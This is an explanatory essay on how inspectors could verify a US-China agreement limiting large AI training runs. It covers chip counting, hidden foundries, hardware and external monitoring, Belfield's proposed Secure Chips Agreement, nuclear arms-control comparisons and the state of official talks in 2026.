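Neither Washington nor Beijing can limit AI development everywhere by itself. They would have to agree on a limit, and each would want evidence that the other was keeping to it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how inspectors could collect that evidence for rules on computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for months at a time. A rule might require developers to test a large model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or ban training runs above a certain size.

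Each government would declare its large clusters and what they run. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work happened as described and complied with the rules, that the declared clusters ran no other large jobs, and that no large cluster went undeclared.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of false declarations about known data centres but find only 40% of hidden clusters. The government would build a hidden cluster and face a 40% chance of discovery, however good the other checks were. Three independent ways of searching for hidden clusters, each with a 40% chance of success, would raise that chance to 78% (1 − 0.6³).

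| What inspectors need to know | With one supply chain | With two |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Production records from a few companies | Each side's declaration, plus inspections of its foundries |
| Where they are | Random checks against a nearly complete register | The same checks, plus a search for unregistered chips |
| What they run | Features inside the chips, external devices and staff | Mainly external devices and staff |

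### Counting the chips

With one supply chain, a few companies could provide nearly all the records. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a register could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The records could also be checked against each other, because the number of dies TSMC made has to be consistent with the number of chips Nvidia sold.

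Inspectors could then visit a random sample of the registered chips. If someone had diverted 5% of them, checking 60 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The sample can be this small even if the register lists millions of chips, but sampling can't detect chips that were never registered.

With two supply chains, American inspectors would have to start from China's own figure for the AI chips its foundries made. They could count the wafers going into SMIC's factories and the packaged chips coming out, but SMIC could easily cheat by understating its yield, the share of dies that work. If it declared a yield of 35% when the true figure was 38.5%, it would have 10% more working dies than it admitted, from the same number of wafers. Inspectors could ask to examine the rejected dies. They could also compare the chip count with memory production, though that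 would work less well for chips like Huawei's 950PR, whose memory seems to resemble the kind in phones.

China would have unusual difficulty checking the other side's compliance, because most American-designed AI chips are made in Taiwan. Beijing does not recognise Taiwan's government, and Taipei would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at TSMC. An international agency might be able to carry out the inspections instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has inspected Taiwan's reactors for decades, although Taiwan is not a member.

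### How large a cluster could a false declaration hide?

Chinese factories will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, on the estimate based on Epoch AI's figures. If China's declaration were 5% too low, it would leave out:

1,100,000 × 5% = 55,000 H100-equivalents

That is almost twice the 29,000 a developer would need to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, with the chips running at 40% of their peak speed. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to know China's output to within 2.6%. At the 8% of peak speed that Meituan seems to have achieved, the run would take 146,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors could tolerate an error of 13%.

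At its expected 2026 capacity of 60,000 advanced wafers a month, SMIC could make the logic dies for the missing chips in about a day. The 29,000 H100-equivalents would require some 1,900 wafers, at about 30 Ascend 950s per wafer.

The same percentage error hides far more on the side that makes more chips:

| Error in declared output | China, 2026 (1.1 million) | Nvidia, 2026 (23 million) |
|---|---|---|
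| 1% | 11,000 | 230,000 |
| 5% | 55,000 | 1,150,000 |
| 10% | 110,000 | 2,300,000 |

A 5% error in Nvidia's figures would exceed China's entire output for the year, so Beijing would have at least as much reason as Washington to insist on precise counts. Beijing would have an easier time checking, though, because Nvidia publishes audited accounts, while Huawei is not publicly traded and discloses much less. Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents are about 5.9 million actual chips, so leaving out 5% would mean hiding the sale of about 295,000 chips, worth about $12 billion at $40,000 each.

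Errors also add up for as long as the chips remain useful. Three years of 5% errors at China's 2026 output would allow 165,000 H100-equivalents to go uncounted. Any agreement would also start with an uncertain stock of existing chips, including Nvidia chips already smuggled into China.

A developer that has the chips must still hide the cluster. The 55,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to conceal at one site. The developer could spread the chips over several smaller sites, and Baker and colleagues warn that progress in training across separate data centres makes satellite searches less reliable.

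### An undeclared foundry

An undeclared factory would be worse than a small error in the output of a known one. A production line processing only 1,000 wafers a month at SMIC's yield could make about 360,000 Ascend 950s a year, the equivalent of 180,000 H100s. If each wafer passed through an immersion lithography machine 60 times, and the machine handled 150 wafers an hour, it would be busy for 400 hours a month. In principle, a secret foundry of this size would need only one lithography machine, although it would also need many other tools and a large skilled staff.

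As long as every advanced foundry uses ASML's machines, inspectors can start with the company's sales and service records. A Chinese-made machine would have no such records outside China. An agreement covering two separate supply chains might therefore have to include lithography machines as well as chips. The machines should be easier to track, because there are far fewer of them and each is about the size of a bus.

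The Chinese EUV project gives some idea of how long a government can keep such work secret. The team finished its prototype in early 2025, and it stayed secret for most of a year, until people who knew about the project talked and Reuters reported on it that December.

### Checking what the chips run

The most precise way to learn what a chip has done is to have it keep a signed record, but the inspector then has to trust the chip's maker. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the main obstacles, especially for an agreement between the United States and China. Even trusted companies have a mixed record of securing this technology. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

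Decoupling changes who has reason to distrust the chips in a Chinese data centre. If the chips are Nvidia's, American inspectors may believe what they report, but the Chinese owner must worry about spying or sabotage. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied having installed. If the chips are Huawei's, the owner can worry less, but the inspectors have no reason to believe the reports. Separate supply chains may make Beijing more willing to join an agreement while making one way of verifying it much weaker.

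External devices avoid some of this problem. Inspectors could attach network taps, which record a sample of the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure power use. Both governments would approve the same simple design and take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions. The devices could work with Huawei's chips or Nvidia's, and technicians could add some versions to existing data centres.

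Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating random parts of it on a small "trusted cluster" and seeing whether they got roughly the same result. The inspecting side would supply and control the computers, and the developer's side would control the room around them so that only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", could leave.

Separate supply chains make an agreement harder to verify. American inspectors could check a Chinese developer's computation by repeating it on Huawei chips, but those chips might contain hidden functions that produce the expected answer. The developer could instead convert its code to run on American chips, but the results might not match exactly. Simulating a Huawei chip in software would cost roughly 10,000 times as much as using one. Baker and colleagues suggest combining several imperfect checks, such as converting some of the code and comparing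 the chips' power use with the level expected from their design.

External devices also can't account for every operation. Precise measurements might require one device per chip, or millions in total. Using fewer would leave a larger share of the computing power unexplained, and this matters more each year as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

Inspectors can learn from people regardless of who made the chips. Baker and colleagues propose rewards for whistleblowers, regular private interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many possible sources. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose a small, loyal team and watched it closely. If AI automated more of the research, fewer people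 would know about the project.

Technical checks are not ready for a treaty. Ansari found that the hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most, including meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a model was trained on, are among the least developed. Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, similar to the IAEA's approach, because it is unrealistic to aim for hardware that a determined government could never tamper with. Hardware that reveals tampering is useful only if inspectors can return to examine it. The proposal for meters inside chips also assumes that a few manufacturers will still make nearly all AI chips when the mechanisms are finished, whereas Baker and colleagues allow for suppliers that distrust each other.

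### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's plan relies much more on a single supply chain. It borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids members to export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large numbers of the best AI chips only to countries that regulated advanced AI to an agreed standard. A new International AI Agency would set the standard and check compliance.

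The members would build up the agreement in four stages:

1. They would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner in a register.
2. They would hold each owner responsible for passing the chip on lawfully, and auditors would check a random sample.
3. They would require security features in new chips, possibly including location checks and limits on networking.
4. They would refuse large quantities of advanced chips to countries outside the agency's system.

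A country that later met the standard could start buying again. Belfield argues that this would offer China a better deal than the export controls, which give it no such way to regain access. Buyers could not easily avoid the standard by stockpiling, because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

All of this assumes that the members make every leading AI chip. Belfield considered the chip supply chain easier to control than the nuclear one because many steps have only one to three companies, while each kind of equipment on the nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. In 2024 Belfield judged Chinese self-sufficiency to be "years if not decades away". That may still be right for the most advanced chips, but an agreement that denies a country large training runs also depends on controlling less advanced ones. China's current output is enough for dozens of 10²⁶-operation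 training runs a year if developers use the chips efficiently.

The threat of exclusion is therefore weakening faster for China than for anyone else. A Gulf state that wants a large data centre still has to buy mostly American-designed chips, because Huawei has few to spare. Even without China, the Secure Chips Agreement could work for such buyers for some years, and it could work for longer if China joined as a supplier.

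The nuclear regime worked even though its suppliers were rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union had separate nuclear industries, but both wanted to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s to coordinate export rules, and China joined in 2004. The United States and China could in theory agree not to sell large computing clusters to countries without proper AI regulation. They would first have to care more about the danger of poorly regulated AI than about winning customers from each other.

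### What would hold an agreement together?

If neither side can cut off the other's chips, an agreement has to rest on reciprocity. Each side would comply because it expects that if it broke the agreement, the other would too. Governments could still respond to violations with sanctions or cyberattacks, but those are riskier than refusing an export licence.

Some people expect reciprocity to work better once the United States and China are closer to equal. As long as the United States can hope to keep China behind by withholding chips, it has little reason to limit its own developers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and security preserve the American lead. A Chinese supply chain makes that alternative less attractive and could make the United States more willing to negotiate.

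A limit on chip production would be hard to choose because China's output is still far below Nvidia's. A cap of 2 million H100-equivalents a year for each country would force Nvidia to cut its output by 91% but let China nearly double its own. A freeze at present levels would leave China with about a twentieth of Nvidia's output. A limit on the size of a single training run would be easier to negotiate because it would not fix either country's total supply of chips. It would still restrict American companies more at first, since they have far more chips with which to exceed it.

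Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute could last indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification as a way to ensure that governments understand the newest AI abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. With two separate supply chains, that aim is more realistic than a permanent ban because inspectors would only have to track the largest projects.

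### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Nuclear history supports the idea that rivals with separate production can agree on limits. In 1946 the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under international control but would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when they had roughly comparable forces. But they did not always need comparable forces to reach an agreement. They agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear testing in 1963, when the United States was well ahead.

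Belfield recounts that Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control, so the early agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence that each country could collect by itself. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles finally put American inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah, to monitor what left the gates. Posting inspectors at SMIC and TSMC to count chips would be a close equivalent.

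Chips would be harder to account for than the missiles, bombers and launchers that treaties on long-range weapons mostly counted, which are large and few. Governments have had trouble accounting for smaller quantities of material even at home. When the US Department of Energy published its plutonium accounts in 1996, its records and its measured stocks differed by 2.8 tonnes out of 111.4, or 2.5%. A similar error of 2.6% could hide enough Chinese chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

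A small violation could also matter more under an AI agreement than under a nuclear one. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. A country that hid another 50 would have gained almost nothing, because the other could still destroy it. But if an agreement bans a dangerous kind of AI training, a single hidden run may be enough to defeat the ban.

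Other differences make chips easier to control than nuclear weapons. A hidden stock of AI chips loses most of its value within a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands. A cluster also needs a great deal of power to be useful, unlike a stored warhead, which needs almost none.

Commercial secrecy is a further difficulty. The data centres that inspectors would visit hold the most valuable property of large companies, whereas missile factories had few private customers. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The convention still has no inspection system. China, however, accepts international inspectors at its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not reject visits to commercial sites on principle.

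China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons, and the main examples of verified limits between rivals are US-Soviet agreements. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear arms in the first three-way talks between the leaders of their countries, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026). A treaty that limited Chinese missiles would be a better sign that an AI agreement is possible than any Cold War treaty.

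### Where the official talks stand

The US and Chinese governments are discussing AI, but neither has publicly proposed counting chips or inspecting data centres. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials see the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. China's Commerce Ministry said the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

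Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would be in November. On 8 October the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning declined to give a date or confirm that senior officials would attend, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Since then, neither government seems to have announced that a separate November round took place.

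In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Shared testing methods would help with an agreement, since inspectors from both countries would need to agree on what makes a model dangerous. The incident channel is less developed. A week after the speech, officials had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

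When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because a person can approve a machine's decision without properly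 considering it.

Chinese officials present their country as the one that wants cooperation. In September the Foreign Ministry called for more exchanges to "seek consensus" as AI develops, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). When a reporter asked in November about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, Mao called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups, China News Service reported.

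Beijing would probably reject a Secure Chips Agreement led by the United States and its allies. China's public position fits better with an agreement between equals, but that position does not cover whether it would let foreign inspectors into SMIC's factories. Washington has not offered to open American data centres to inspection either.
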